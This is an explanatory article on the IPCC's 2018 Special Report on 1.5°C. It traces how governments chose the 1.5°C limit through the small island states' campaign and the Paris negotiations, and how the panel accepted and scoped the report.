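# The IPCC Special Report on 1.5°C: scientific assessment of a limit chosen by governments

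## The climate panel, the climate treaty and how a report is made

*Global Warming of 1.5°C* is a scientific assessment published on 8 October 2018 by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body for assessing climate science. It compares a world 1.5°C warmer than in pre-industrial times with one 2°C warmer, and examines what it would take to limit warming to 1.5°C. Governments, not the panel, chose the 1.5°C limit. In the Paris Agreement of December 2015, they agreed to pursue efforts to keep warming within it. In the decision adopting the agreement, they also invited the IPCC to report in 2018 on the impacts of 1.5°C of warming and the emissions that would go with it.

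In 2015 governments asked scientists what a goal they had already chosen would mean, which was an unusual order of events. Much of the panel's earlier and more contentious work aimed to help governments find a goal, according to Mahony's *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*, a history of how the panel has handled its relations with policy.

### The convention and the word "dangerous"

Both the limit and the report go back to one treaty, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). According to the International Institute for Environment and Development's *Pocket Guide to the UNFCCC*, governments adopted the convention in New York on 9 May 1992, it entered into force on 21 March 1994, and it now has near-universal membership. As a framework, it sets out an objective, principles and institutions, and leaves most specific commitments to later agreements, mainly the Kyoto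 Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015.

The countries that have joined the convention are called its parties. They normally meet once a year as the Conference of the Parties (COP), the convention's highest decision-making body. The Paris meeting was the twenty-first, so it is known as COP21. Paragraph 21 of its first decision, 1/CP.21, contains the invitation to the IPCC.

Article 2 of the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention* states the treaty's objective, which is to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system" ("anthropogenic" means caused by people). The article adds that the world should reach this level soon enough for ecosystems to adapt naturally, food production to remain secure and economic development to continue sustainably. It gives no number, and the convention does not define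 "dangerous".

Science alone cannot determine what level of warming is dangerous. An agronomist can estimate how much of its harvest a region would lose at a given level of warming, but whether that loss is dangerous depends on how much people are prepared to accept and what they would give up to avoid it. Long before the Paris Agreement, the IPCC's *Climate Change 2001* (2001), the synthesis of its third full assessment, stated that the sciences can provide essential evidence for deciding what is dangerous, but that such decisions are "value judgments determined through socio-political processes". The answer also varies by region, because the same change in climate does more harm where people are less able to adapt. There is also no common unit for adding up the harms. The longer text of the same synthesis notes that no single indicator, including money, captures the relevant range of risks.

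Six years later the IPCC (2007) pointed to two further difficulties. The condition about economic development can support either a stricter or a looser limit, because both climate change and costly measures against it can damage development. Governments could also define a limit using different quantities, such as the concentration of greenhouse gases, global mean temperature, sea level or the acidity of the oceans. Setting a limit of 1.5°C therefore involves choosing both a quantity and a number, and neither choice follows from the text of Article 2.

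### Governments and scientists in one body

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the United Nations Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. The "Panel" in its name refers to government representatives meeting in plenary session, not to a committee of scientists (IPCC, 2010). Any member state of the UN or the WMO may take part, and 195 countries are members. The governments decide which reports to commission, agree on the outlines and the budget, and elect a Bureau of climate experts from all regions to oversee the work. A Bureau serves for one assessment cycle of five to seven years. The one that took office in October 2015 had 34 members.

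Scientists write the reports as volunteers, without pay from the IPCC. Their universities and institutes pay for their time, and their governments usually pay for their travel. The IPCC's permanent secretariat in Geneva has about a dozen staff.

Scientists can work on IPCC reports even when their government takes no part in the panel. According to Columbia Law School's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026), the United States announced on 7 January 2026 that it was withdrawing from 66 international organisations, including the UNFCCC and the IPCC. A party can leave the UNFCCC by giving a year's written notice. The IPCC is not a treaty and has no exit procedure, so a government leaves by ceasing to take part, and American delegates had already missed both plenary sessions in 2025. Yet Carbon Brief, in *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC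 and IPCC could mean* (2026), counted 55 authors from US institutions, nominated through channels other than the US government, in the three working-group reports now in preparation.

The panel has three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II covers impacts, adaptation and vulnerability, and Working Group III covers mitigation, which means reducing emissions and removing greenhouse gases from the air. The groups assess published research and do no new research themselves. Their authors judge how strong the published work is and report where it agrees, conflicts or has gaps. A commissioned report can therefore assess only questions that researchers have already studied.

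A full assessment report takes a whole cycle to produce and consists of a volume from each working group and a synthesis report that combines them. The panel completed the first assessment report in 1990 and the fifth in 2014. A special report is shorter and covers one subject, often one that cuts across the working groups. Earlier examples include the reports on carbon capture and storage (2005) and renewable energy (2011). *Global Warming of 1.5°C* was the first report of the sixth cycle and the first that all three working groups produced together.

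The panel's rule about its relation to policy has several wordings. *Principles Governing IPCC Work* (IPCC, 2013) requires reports to be "neutral with respect to policy", but allows them to deal objectively with matters relevant to applying particular policies. In a description of itself from the same year, quoted by Mahony, the panel called its work policy-relevant and policy-neutral but "never policy-prescriptive". The common short form is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Almost the same wording appears in *Summary report, 11–13 April 2016* (2016) by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), which reports on environmental negotiations.

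The wordings differ slightly in meaning. Authors can avoid prescribing by recommending nothing, but neutrality requires more, since the choice of questions and options to examine can also favour one side. In practice, authors follow the rule largely by writing conditional findings, which state what follows if governments hold warming to a given level. Scholars disagree about whether a report on a single chosen limit can be neutral about that limit.

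### From outline to final draft

A report begins with a scoping meeting, where experts nominated by governments, observer organisations and Bureau members draft an outline. The Panel then decides in plenary whether to go ahead and agrees on the scope, outline, schedule and budget. According to the IPCC's *History* of the 1.5°C report, the scoping meeting took place in Geneva in August 2016, and the Panel approved the outline in Bangkok that October.

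The full title came with the outline. It adds a subtitle to the four words on the cover, *Global Warming of 1.5°C*. The subtitle names two subjects, the effects of 1.5°C of warming and the emission pathways that go with it. It places both "in the context of strengthening the global response to the threat of climate change", alongside sustainable development and the eradication of poverty. The two subjects closely follow the invitation, and the Panel added the part that begins "in the context of". The usual abbreviation for the report is SR15.

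The outline divided the report into five chapters and allotted pages to each. Chapter 1 (15 pages) sets out the context, definitions and methods. Chapter 2 (40 pages) covers pathways, which are modelled courses of future emissions and of the energy and land use that produce them. Chapter 3, the longest at 60 pages, covers impacts on natural and human systems and compares the risks at 1.5°C with those at 2°C. Chapter 4 (50 pages) covers how economies and societies could make the necessary changes and adapt to the warming that remains. Chapter 5 (20 pages) covers sustainable development, poverty and inequality. The Panel also listed topics under each chapter title, but told authors to treat the lists as indicative (IPCC, *Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) Products, Outline of the Special Report on 1.5°C*, 2016).

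Governments influence content most clearly at this stage, before drafting begins. *Governmental Approval*, a study of their role in the process, describes disputes over whether terms such as "fossil fuel" may appear in outlines. Once the outline is settled, the authors work on their own.

Governments and observer organisations nominated 541 experts for the 1.5°C report. The Bureaux of the three working groups selected 74 of them as authors, 14 to coordinate chapters and 60 as lead authors, and appointed 17 review editors to check that the authors dealt properly with comments. These 91 people lived in 40 countries. The Bureaux had to balance scientific views, regions, gender, and people with and without IPCC experience. Chapter teams also brought in 133 contributing authors, who supplied pieces of text, graphs or data. The authors could use literature that journals had accepted by 15 May 2018,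 and they cited more than 6,000 works.

Experts then review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. In the last round, only governments review the Summary for Policymakers, the short text at the front of the report. The review periods below come from the timetable the Panel set in 2016, and the comment counts come from the IPCC (2018) press release.

| Draft | Reviewers | Review period | Comments |
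|---|---|---|---|
| First Order Draft | Experts | 31 July – 24 September 2017 | 12,895 |
| Second Order Draft | Experts and governments | 1 January – 25 February 2018 | 25,476 |
| Final Government Draft | Governments | 4 June – 29 July 2018 | 3,630 |

According to the IPCC's *Preface* to the report, 796 individual experts and 65 governments submitted 42,001 comments on the drafts. Under its rules, the panel publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies once the report is final, so outsiders can check how the authors answered a given objection.

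### Confidence and likelihood

Authors also have to tell readers how sure they are, using the panel's fixed vocabulary, which has two scales. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out this vocabulary, and the panel kept the note in force for the sixth cycle.

Confidence is a judgment about whether a finding is valid, expressed on five levels from "very low" to "very high" rather than as a percentage. It depends on the amount, type, quality and consistency of the evidence, and on the degree of agreement. If field measurements, laboratory work and models all indicate that a crop yields less in hotter summers, and the specialists agree, a chapter team can assign "high confidence" to that finding.

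Likelihood does. It is for cases where authors can put a probability on an outcome, from observations, models or a formal survey of experts:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | At least 99% |
| Very likely | At least 90% |
| Likely | At least 66% |
| About as likely as not | Between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | At most 33% |
| Very unlikely | At most 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | At most 1% |

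If authors write that sea level at some port will "likely" rise by 30 to 60 centimetres, they put the chance of a rise in that range at two in three or better, which leaves up to a one in three chance that it falls outside. "Likely" is therefore a weaker claim than the everyday sense of the word may suggest.

Where one finding depends on another, the guidance by Mastrandrea and colleagues asks authors to judge the cause and the effect separately. This matters especially in a report about a chosen limit, where a team may have high confidence in what 1.5°C of warming would do to an ecosystem but very little confidence that warming will stop there. The guidance also warns that framing affects readers, who take a 10% chance of dying as worse news than a 90% chance of surviving, and it advises authors to consider giving both figures.

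### Line-by-line approval

The procedures of the IPCC (2013) distinguish between accepting a text and approving it. Governments accept the long chapters as a whole, as a comprehensive and balanced account, and the authors remain responsible for the content. They approve the Summary for Policymakers, which means delegates discuss and agree on every line. The authors who coordinated the chapters advise on whether the wording still fits the underlying report. Delegates must do their best to reach consensus, so one delegation can hold up a sentence for hours. If they cannot reach it, the differing views are explained and, on request, recorded.

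The summary must agree with the chapters, but authors may also change a chapter after acceptance where necessary to make it consistent with the summary that governments have approved. They must list such changes in writing.

This process benefits the panel because governments that have put their names to the science cannot easily disown it later. But Mahony cites an argument by Brysse and colleagues (2013) that the panel's procedures also lead it to "err on the side of least drama" and to leave out uncertain or controversial material that policymakers might need.

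The session for the 1.5°C report took place in Incheon, South Korea, from 1 to 6 October 2018, a week later than planned. More than 500 participants from over 130 countries attended, according to IISD's *Limiting Global Warming to 1.5C Will Require Unprecedented Transitions* (2018). James Ford, a lead author of Chapter 4, had heard beforehand that some people feared the report would not be approved. He recalled in the University of Leeds' *The most policy relevant, solution focussed report on climate change yet* that the final sitting lasted 30 hours without a break. The governments approved the summary on Saturday, 6 October, and the panel released it two days later.

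## How 1.5°C was chosen as a limit

### Limits and physical thresholds

In climate policy, a limit is a level of warming that governments agree to try not to exceed. It differs from a physical threshold, which is a point at which a natural system changes abruptly or irreversibly. For example, an ice sheet might begin to retreat once the air above it warms by a certain amount, and not grow back when the air cools again. Researchers can look for a physical threshold in models and in the geological record, but they cannot find a limit this way because governments have to set it.

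The 1.5°C limit is similar to a speed limit. Engineers can measure how stopping distances and deaths rise with speed, but nothing special happens to a car at 50 kilometres an hour. A town picks 50 because drivers need one number and its council finds the remaining accidents tolerable. A widely cited history of the 2°C figure makes the same comparison, according to *An Argument of Degree*, an article from the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group.

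Limits and thresholds can still be connected. If scientists suspect that a threshold lies between 1.5°C and 3°C, governments may set a limit at the bottom of that range. The science then supports a limit in that region, but governments still have to decide how large a safety margin to leave and how much risk of error to accept.

### Where 2°C came from

The figure of 2°C is older than the climate convention. According to the climate physicist Piers Forster in The Conversation (2022), the US economist William Nordhaus claimed in the 1970s that warming of more than 2°C would take the climate beyond anything human civilisation had experienced. By 1990, Forster writes, scientists had described 2°C as the point beyond which the risk of extensive and unpredictable damage would rise rapidly. In the early 1990s, according to National Geographic, several scientific panels suggested 2°C as a way to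 keep the climate near the stable conditions of the previous 12,000 years. The 1990 statement comes closest to describing a physical threshold. The other two arguments are about leaving the range of climates people have known, and would have supported 1.8°C or 2.2°C about equally well.

European environment ministers turned the figure into policy at a meeting on 25 and 26 June 1996. After considering the IPCC's second assessment report, published the year before, they agreed that global average temperatures "should not exceed 2 degrees above pre-industrial level", according to DeSmog (2022), a climate news site. European heads of government confirmed the position in 2005 and 2007. Elsewhere, international policy focused on the amount of CO2 in the air until the early 2000s, Forster said in Climatica's *1.5 and 2°C*.

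Along with their temperature limit, the ministers had said that CO2 concentrations below 550 parts per million (ppm) should guide efforts to cut emissions. According to the UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015), later IPCC scenarios for staying below 2°C had concentrations of 430 to 480 ppm in 2100, even when other greenhouse gases were counted along with CO2. The estimate of what 2°C required had become much stricter, although the temperature limit had not changed.

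The 2°C limit reached the UN negotiations in Copenhagen in December 2009. Governments had met there to agree a successor to the Kyoto Protocol, but the United States and China disagreed too much, and the conference only "noted" a short text called the Copenhagen Accord. As quoted in *Young People's Burden* (2016), the accord called for cuts in emissions to "hold the increase of global temperature below 2°C". Some 141 countries signed on to it, according to Common Dreams, a progressive US news site.

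A year later in Cancún, COP16 wrote the 2°C limit into a formal decision. The decision states that deep cuts in emissions "are required according to science", and cites the IPCC's fourth assessment report, published in 2007. It cites science as the reason for the cuts needed to meet the limit, not for the limit itself, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that the IPCC had recommended 2°C.

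In *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* (2016), Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues argue that no scientific assessment had clearly justified or defended 2°C as a safe limit, and that the many people who thought scientists had identified it as safe were mistaken. They call the figure "a political consensus" on what policymakers at the time thought both achievable and tolerable, and they question whether global mean temperature is a meaningful quantity to limit.

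The IPCC never endorsed 2°C, but its own rules prevented it from declaring any level of warming acceptable, so the lack of an endorsement doesn't show whether 2°C was a sensible choice. Individual scientists were free to judge the target, and some criticised it harshly. Hansen and Sato, in *Paleoclimate Implications for Human-Made Climate Change* (2011), called a 2°C target "not safe or appropriate". They argued that 2°C of warming would make the Earth much warmer than it was in the Eemian, a warm period before the last ice age when sea level was 4 to 6 metres higher than today. They also suspected that the figure was chosen partly because it seemed politically realistic.

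Other critics thought 2°C was unrealistic as well as poorly chosen. David Victor, a professor of international relations at the University of California, San Diego, told National Geographic that the number "isn't very well connected to the damage humans are doing to the climate". In *getting over the 2 degree limit on global warming* (2014), he and Kennel replied to critics who insisted that the figure came from the science. The dispute over whether science or politics had produced the 2°C limit began before 1.5°C entered a treaty.

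### The small island states' campaign

The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) formed in 1990 so that low-lying and island countries could negotiate jointly in the climate talks. By 2017 it had 39 members and five observers, which made up a fifth of the UN's membership but about 5% of the world's population, according to Ourbak and Magnan (2017), in *The Paris Agreement and climate change negotiations*. Its members emit very little of the world's greenhouse gas, so they had no large emissions cuts to offer and relied instead on moral standing, scientific evidence and the votes of allies.

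In 2008 AOSIS commissioned research from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, which found that 2°C of warming would devastate small island states. At the climate conference in Poznań that December, AOSIS argued that the next agreement should limit warming to 1.5°C. *Leading from the Frontline* (Morgan, Carter and Manoa, 2024), a history of Pacific climate diplomacy, describes how "1.5 to stay alive" then became the islands' rallying cry.

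AOSIS based its case largely on how warming would affect the sea and coasts. Forster notes that new research suggested sea level would rise faster than earlier assessments had predicted, which threatened the existence of some islands. Researchers also expected coral bleaching and coastal erosion to become more frequent and severe. These findings explain why the islands rejected 2°C, but they do not point to 1.5°C in particular, and AOSIS often asked for less warming than that. At Copenhagen, Grenada's prime minister Tillman Thomas called on its behalf for warming "well below 1.5 degrees Celsius", Common Dreams reports.

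At Copenhagen, AOSIS proposed a draft treaty, and Tuvalu, one of its members, proposed its own legal text. Both aimed to limit warming to 1.5°C and cut global emissions by 85% from 1990 levels by 2050. Their main allies were the least developed countries, a UN category of the world's poorest states, many of them in Africa. Bruno Sekoli of Lesotho, who chaired the group, said 2°C of warming would have "unmanageable consequences" and leave millions suffering from hunger, disease, floods and water shortages.

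By the end of the conference, more than 100 countries supported the call for 1.5°C, according to Morgan and colleagues. The industrialised countries and the larger developing ones, such as China and India, did not. Australia also worked against the proposal within the Pacific. A few months earlier, it had persuaded island leaders to sign a regional statement endorsing 2°C. In Copenhagen, Tuvalu's prime minister complained that his Australian counterpart, Kevin Rudd, was lobbying Pacific governments to weaken their position.

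The small island states failed to get a 1.5°C limit adopted in Copenhagen, but the Cancún decision that adopted 2°C also required a periodic review of whether that limit was adequate. The first review, scheduled for 2013 to 2015, was to consider strengthening the limit to 1.5°C. From the 2011 Durban conference onward, the small islands and least developed countries also repeatedly inserted 1.5°C into drafts of the agreement due in 2015.

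Scientists took part in the campaign throughout. Bill Hare of Climate Analytics, a climate research organisation, advised the government of St Lucia and sat in on the Paris negotiations. In a briefing published the month before Paris, *Short Paper on the UNFCCC Structured Expert Dialogue on the 2013–2015 Review* (Schleussner, Schaeffer and Hare, 2015), he and two colleagues called the review's report an "indispensable source" for judging the limit. Several of the best accounts of how 1.5°C was adopted come from people with a stake in it, which is relevant when they describe the science as decisive.

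### The Structured Expert Dialogue

COP18 set up the Structured Expert Dialogue in 2012 to provide the review with scientific advice. Ourbak and Magnan credit AOSIS with getting it onto the agenda. The dialogue was unusual in that government negotiators questioned scientists face to face instead of reading a finished report. Its four sessions were spread over five meetings between June 2013 and February 2015.

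The sessions took place alongside the regular UNFCCC talks, and any government or observer could attend. More than 70 experts took part, 30 of them from the IPCC and others from UN agencies and regional bodies. Fifty-three experts gave 60 presentations. In the moderated discussion that followed, negotiators asked roughly 260 questions and received more than 330 answers. Half the time was spent on whether the 2°C limit was adequate and half on whether the world was on course to meet it.

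Zou Ji of China and Fischlin, who later reported on the exercise to the IPCC (Fischlin, 2016), co-facilitated the dialogue. They summarized the results in a technical summary with ten messages. Governments approve IPCC summaries line by line but did not do so for this one, which gave the co-facilitators more freedom in what they wrote but gave their conclusions less authority. The summary includes a caution that its views do not take precedence over the IPCC's fifth assessment report.

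At the opening session in Bonn, Chris Field of the IPCC said that before negotiators could call a level of warming dangerous, they would have to settle which impacts they wanted to avoid, in what kind of future society, with what probability and for whom. Negotiators later asked which levels of impact were safe. The experts replied that this depended on the scale, frequency and severity of the impact, and on a value judgment. They said the 0.85°C of warming that had occurred by then could be unsafe for a village already facing severe impacts.

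That answer undermined the usual case for 2°C, that it was a "guardrail" below which the world was safe. The co-facilitators called this "inadequate" and proposed treating 2°C as a "defence line" that governments should hold stringently, though less warming would be preferable. Limiting warming to 2°C would prevent much of the harm expected at 4°C, where business as usual was leading. But people with little capacity to adapt, notably the poor, would still face very high risks at 2°C, as would systems such as the Arctic and coral reefs.

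The tenth message dealt with 1.5°C and described the science on it as "less robust". One reason is that the IPCC, in its fifth assessment, had judged each major risk at present, in the near term, at 2°C and at 4°C, but not at 1.5°C. IPCC experts suggested using the near-term estimates as a rough stand-in, since warming in that period would be around 1.5°C. The substitute is crude because oceans and ice sheets go on responding for centuries, so a world passing through 1.5°C differs from one that stays there.

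Experts also found it difficult to separate the effects of 1.5°C from those of 2°C on farming and human societies, and poor understanding of glaciers and permafrost added to the uncertainty. They identified some likely advantages of the lower limit, such as the survival of up to half of coral reefs, but the IPCC would have to measure the differences properly later. They also warned that, compared with 2°C, the lower limit would require countries to deploy the same technologies faster and rely more on removing CO2 from the air, and that some of the necessary policies might slow efforts to reduce poverty.

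The co-facilitators concluded from this evidence that governments "may wish to take a precautionary route" and aim as far below 2°C as possible. That advice depends on a view about how to act under uncertainty. Someone more worried about the costs could have read the same evidence and kept the 2°C limit until researchers knew more. The co-facilitators were fairly open about making this judgement, writing that they were "of the view" that governments would benefit from restating their goal as a defence line.

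Governments then disagreed over what to do with the report. When they met in Bonn in June 2015, some warned against picking and choosing among its findings, Chiew reported in *2013-2015 review* for the Third World Network (TWN), which follows the talks for developing-country audiences. Saudi Arabia and China questioned the push for a substantive decision and wanted a procedural one. China later argued that governments had not yet agreed whether to reach a decision at all, so they had no basis for going through a draft line by line, TWN reported.

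These objections were about procedure and did not reject the science, but they had consequences for the Paris negotiations. A substantive decision could have put into an agreed text that 2°C was inadequate, six months before governments settled the new agreement, and would have made it harder to defend 2°C as the only limit. A procedural decision would only have recorded that the review had taken place.

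### The bargain in Paris

The draft agreement of 20 October 2015 still contained three options for the limit on warming: below 2°C, below "2 or 1.5°C", or below 1.5°C. All three were in square brackets, which negotiators use to mark text not yet agreed. Negotiators had added the third option only that month.

Australia still would not support the 1.5°C limit. In September its prime minister, Tony Abbott, had refused to back it at the Pacific Islands Forum, a regional body that includes Australia and the island states. Kiribati's president, Anote Tong, suggested that Australia should leave the forum if it would not support the islands' position.

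Tony de Brum, foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, had meanwhile been building an alliance across the usual divide between rich and poor countries. During 2015 he brought together a small group of foreign ministers from both sides. They met in secret and wrote sensitive messages by hand for fear of leaks. In Paris a group of African, Caribbean and Pacific states joined the alliance and brought it to almost 100 countries. The United States joined too. De Brum announced this "High Ambition Coalition" halfway through the conference, and then helped draft wording on temperature that Brazil could accept. Brazil negotiated alongside China, India and South Africa, and Morgan and colleagues argue that its support helped keep China and India from vetoing the agreement.

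By the midpoint of the conference, 114 governments supported 1.5°C, according to Climate Analytics' *Turning up the heat* (2015), written by St Lucia's adviser. Saudi Arabia in particular objected. Negotiators from many large countries and groupings were surprised and even shocked that the matter had come up, although it had been in the drafts for four years. Barbados's environment minister, Denis Lowe, told them that leaving 1.5°C out, or including it only as a token, would amount to rejecting his people's right to exist.

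The 1.5°C limit already had more than 100 supporters at Copenhagen in 2009, and the number had hardly grown by 2015, so it cannot alone explain why the islands lost the first time and won the second. By 2015, the expert dialogue had made it difficult to call 2°C safe, and the islands were in a coalition with the United States and the European Union. The French hosts also needed small states to accept the final text and, according to Climate Analytics, understood that many would not accept it without 1.5°C.

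Article 2.1(a) of the Paris Agreement records the compromise. It commits the parties to keeping the rise in global average temperature "well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels" while "pursuing efforts to limit the temperature increase to 1.5°C". It ends by recognising that the lower level would make the risks and impacts of climate change significantly smaller.

This text gave each side part of what it wanted. Countries that had defended 2°C kept it as the level that warming must stay "well below". The islands got 1.5°C included, but with a weaker commitment, because governments can pursue efforts without succeeding. The last clause reflects the dialogue's finding that less warming means less risk, without describing 1.5°C as safe.

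People still disagree about how much the islands won. Fletcher and Hare write in *Why 1.5C matters* that big emitters tried and failed to reduce 1.5°C to a non-binding aspiration. James Fletcher was St Lucia's environment minister, and his country helped to run a key part of the Paris negotiations. Cointe and Guillemot, two French researchers who took no part in the talks, describe 1.5°C as an "aspirational target" in *A history of the 1.5°C target* (2023). The wording of the Paris Agreement gives some support to both views.

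### Science or politics

Climate Analytics holds that science led to the limit, through 25 years of progress in understanding the risks of climate change and the economics and technology of cutting emissions. Schellnhuber, Rahmstorf and Winkelmann (2016), in *Why the right climate target was agreed in Paris*, take a similar view. The sequence of events gives this view some support. AOSIS had its research from Potsdam when it first asked for 1.5°C in Poznań, and it drew on new estimates of sea-level rise. The expert dialogue had also rejected the idea of a safe 2°C before governments met in Paris.

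Most of that evidence, however, was about 2°C. It gave governments good reason to choose a lower limit, but did not establish what that limit should be. The argument that less warming is safer also supports 1.4°C or 1.2°C. The experts in 2015 could not say whether the risks rose gradually between 1.5°C and 2°C or jumped at some point. They had some hints of a jump in evidence from the distant past, but had not identified a physical threshold at 1.5°C.

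Cointe and Guillemot trace the figure instead to a "political impetus" inside the negotiations. Florin Vladu of the UNFCCC secretariat described it in much the same way in his slides for the IPCC's scoping meeting for the report in August 2016 Vladu (2016), in *The IPCC Special Report on [1.5 °C]*. He called the Cancún limit "a policy choice" and the new one a "moral imperative of necessity", as opposed to a scientific question of feasibility. On his last slide, he summed up the change as one from "science informs policy" to "policy directs scientific focus".

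Even the islands' negotiators have put the moral case first. Fletcher and Hare write that the number "was never about feasibility; it was about safety", and they call it a "survival threshold" that would still bring losses. They add that people increasingly see 1.5°C as a physical limit too, because several parts of the climate system might tip beyond it. If later research bears this out, that would be a strong reason to keep the limit, but it would not explain why governments adopted it in 2015.

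Some scholars reject the choice between these readings. *Climate Science for Policy?*, Livingston's 2018 doctoral thesis, which includes a study of the expert dialogue, treats science and politics as "co-produced", meaning that each shapes the other as they develop. Cointe and Guillemot similarly write of a "codependency" between the two. The history of 1.5°C fits this description well. Negotiators commissioned research, researchers advised negotiators, and the review existed because island states had bargained for it. Co-production does not explain who decided what, but the record on that question is fairly clear.

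Scientists established that harm increases with warming and that 2°C could not be called safe for everyone. Island states judged the harm they expected at 2°C unacceptable and proposed 1.5°C. Other governments accepted it in Paris as part of a bargain that also kept 2°C. The number and its place in the agreement were therefore political choices. They were also reasoned and informed, since the campaign for 1.5°C drew on climate research more than many political campaigns do. But research on 1.5°C was still thin when governments agreed to the number, and in paragraph 21 of the decision adopting the Paris Agreement they asked the IPCC for an assessment.

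## The invitation to the panel and its acceptance

### Paragraph 21

In paragraph 21, governments invited the IPCC "to provide a Special Report in 2018" on what 1.5°C of warming above pre-industrial levels would do, and on the "related global greenhouse gas emission pathways". The wording comes from the IPCC's *Follow-up to the 21st Conference of the Parties to the UNFCCC (COP-21)* (2016), in which the panel's secretariat told delegates what the Paris decisions meant for their work.

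The paragraph specified the kind of report, the year, the level of warming and the two subjects, and left everything else to the panel. The panel could even decline to write the report, because the climate conference cannot give the IPCC orders. If it accepted, it would choose the title, outline, authors and methods. The paragraph does not mention 2°C, so governments had not asked for a comparison between the two limits. It also does not define "pre-industrial" or request an assessment of whether the world could still keep within 1.5°C or what that would cost.

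Paragraph 17 of the same decision shows more clearly what governments wanted to know. Before Paris, most of them had submitted pledges to limit their emissions up to 2025 or 2030. The paragraph notes "with concern" that under these pledges the world would emit about 55 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) of greenhouse gases in 2030, and that holding warming below 2°C would require a cut to 40 gigatonnes. For 1.5°C it gives no figure, only "a level to be identified in the special report". Governments had adopted a limit without knowing what emissions it allowed, and they relied on the panel to tell them.

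Governments chose 2018 because they had agreed to hold a "facilitative dialogue" that year, to take a first collective look at whether their efforts matched the agreement's long-term goal for emissions and to inform their next round of pledges. The decision does not explicitly say that the report was for this meeting, but the secretariat inferred it from the dates and from the blank in paragraph 17. Florin Vladu of the UNFCCC secretariat later told the panel that the report would be a main input to the dialogue. A report finished in 2019 might have been better science, but it would have been too late for the dialogue. A more formal review, the global stocktake, would follow in 2023 and every five years after that.

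### Nairobi, April 2016

The panel considered the invitation in Nairobi from 11 to 13 April 2016, four months after Paris. *43rd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-43)* (2016), a record of the meeting by IISD's Earth Negotiations Bulletin, reports that few people doubted the panel would accept. The same states belong to the IPCC and the climate convention, or as someone put it at the meeting, "They are Us". The panel was free to decline, but this mattered little in practice because governments were deciding whether to grant their own request.

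The panel had practical reasons to hesitate. It had 31 proposals for special reports to consider and its next full assessment to produce by 2022. Some delegates and Jim Skea, co-chair of Working Group III, feared that too many special reports would leave the full assessment rushed and thin. Fewer governments were paying into the panel's trust fund each year, and the secretariat warned that the fund's savings would run out by 2017 if this continued. Delegates spent much of the session debating whether to commission two special reports or three. They chose three, covering 1.5°C, land, and the oceans and frozen regions, and postponed a report on cities to the following cycle. The report on 1.5°C had broad support throughout, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded "no clear dissent" on the need for it.

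The governments argued over how to word their acceptance. St Lucia and St Kitts and Nevis opposed merging the report with other proposals on emission pathways, because the result would be broader than the climate conference had requested. Saudi Arabia wanted the decision to refer explicitly to sustainable development, the eradication of poverty and Article 2 of the Paris Agreement, which contains the temperature limits. More than a dozen delegations opposed this, including St Lucia, the Solomon Islands, Chile, Japan, the United States, the European Union and several of its members. They preferred simple language and wanted to leave the content to the scoping meeting. Brazil said it was surprised that anyone would resist a mention of poverty. The United States, Norway and Canada reminded the others that the IPCC was not supposed to work like the climate negotiations.

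Saudi Arabia then agreed to a compromise. The panel accepted the invitation "in the context of the Paris Agreement". It also placed the report in the context of a stronger global response to climate change, sustainable development and the eradication of poverty, and this context appears as the second half of the report's subtitle.

### What the added words changed

The phrase came almost word for word from Article 2 of the Paris Agreement, which aims to strengthen the global response to climate change "in the context of sustainable development and efforts to eradicate poverty". Delegates had accepted these words in December, and the quarrel in Nairobi was over whether they belonged in the commission for a scientific report.

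The Bulletin gives no reason for Saudi Arabia's request, but the country's later interventions suggest that it was concerned about losses to oil exporters. When the panel discussed the outline that October, Saudi Arabia asked for it to cover the "spillover effects" of fast and far-reaching cuts in emissions, which include such losses. Poorer countries had a different interest in the same wording, because some measures to limit warming can make food or energy more expensive and so, as the expert dialogue had warned, slow the reduction of poverty.

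The added words had a large effect on the outline. A report limited to the two subjects in paragraph 21 could have described only a world 1.5°C warmer and the emissions that would lead to it. The outline also gives one chapter to strengthening and implementing the global response and another to sustainable development, poverty and inequality, which together take up 70 of the 185 pages allotted to the five chapters. The IPCC decision on the outline lists ethics and equity among the topics for the opening chapter. It also calls for coverage of the good and bad effects of measures to cut emissions, including how their benefits and burdens would fall on different people.

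This gave governments that worried about the costs of 1.5°C a guarantee that the authors would examine those costs. It also gave the report a title that slightly favours action, since "strengthening the global response" implies that the response ought to be stronger. Every party to the Paris Agreement had already endorsed that aim, but the phrase is awkward in the title of a report that is supposed to be neutral about policy. The panel itself added the phrase, after a request from one of the governments least keen on 1.5°C.

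### The scoping meeting and the Bangkok outline

The panel received 589 nominations for the scoping meeting in Geneva in August 2016 and invited 86 experts, just over half of them from developing countries. A steering committee led by Thelma Krug of Brazil, one of the panel's vice-chairs, had prepared a list of themes and questions and asked governments and observer organisations for their views on the report's content. When the panel met in Bangkok in October to consider the draft outline, Krug reported that the experts had reached consensus on every chapter.

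The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *44th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-44)* (2016) describes how the governments then changed the draft over three days. Many found it too long and too far from what the climate conference had requested. St Lucia complained that only one chapter dealt with impacts, which it thought should come first. Saudi Arabia and Russia wanted to accept the draft unchanged. They pointed out that the choice of 1.5°C was a political decision by the UNFCCC, and Saudi Arabia warned that reopening the outline might leave the panel with no agreement by the end of the week.

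Krug's committee kept the chapters on impacts and pathways at full length, shortened the others, and merged two overlapping chapters on the global response. St Lucia, the Marshall Islands and the Bahamas asked for a second chapter on impacts but did not get one. The Solomon Islands and three Latin American countries asked for an explicit reference to "loss and damage", the negotiators' term for harm that people cannot avoid by adapting. The final outline does not use the term, but it mentions "limits to adaptive capacity", which has some of the same meaning and is less contentious.

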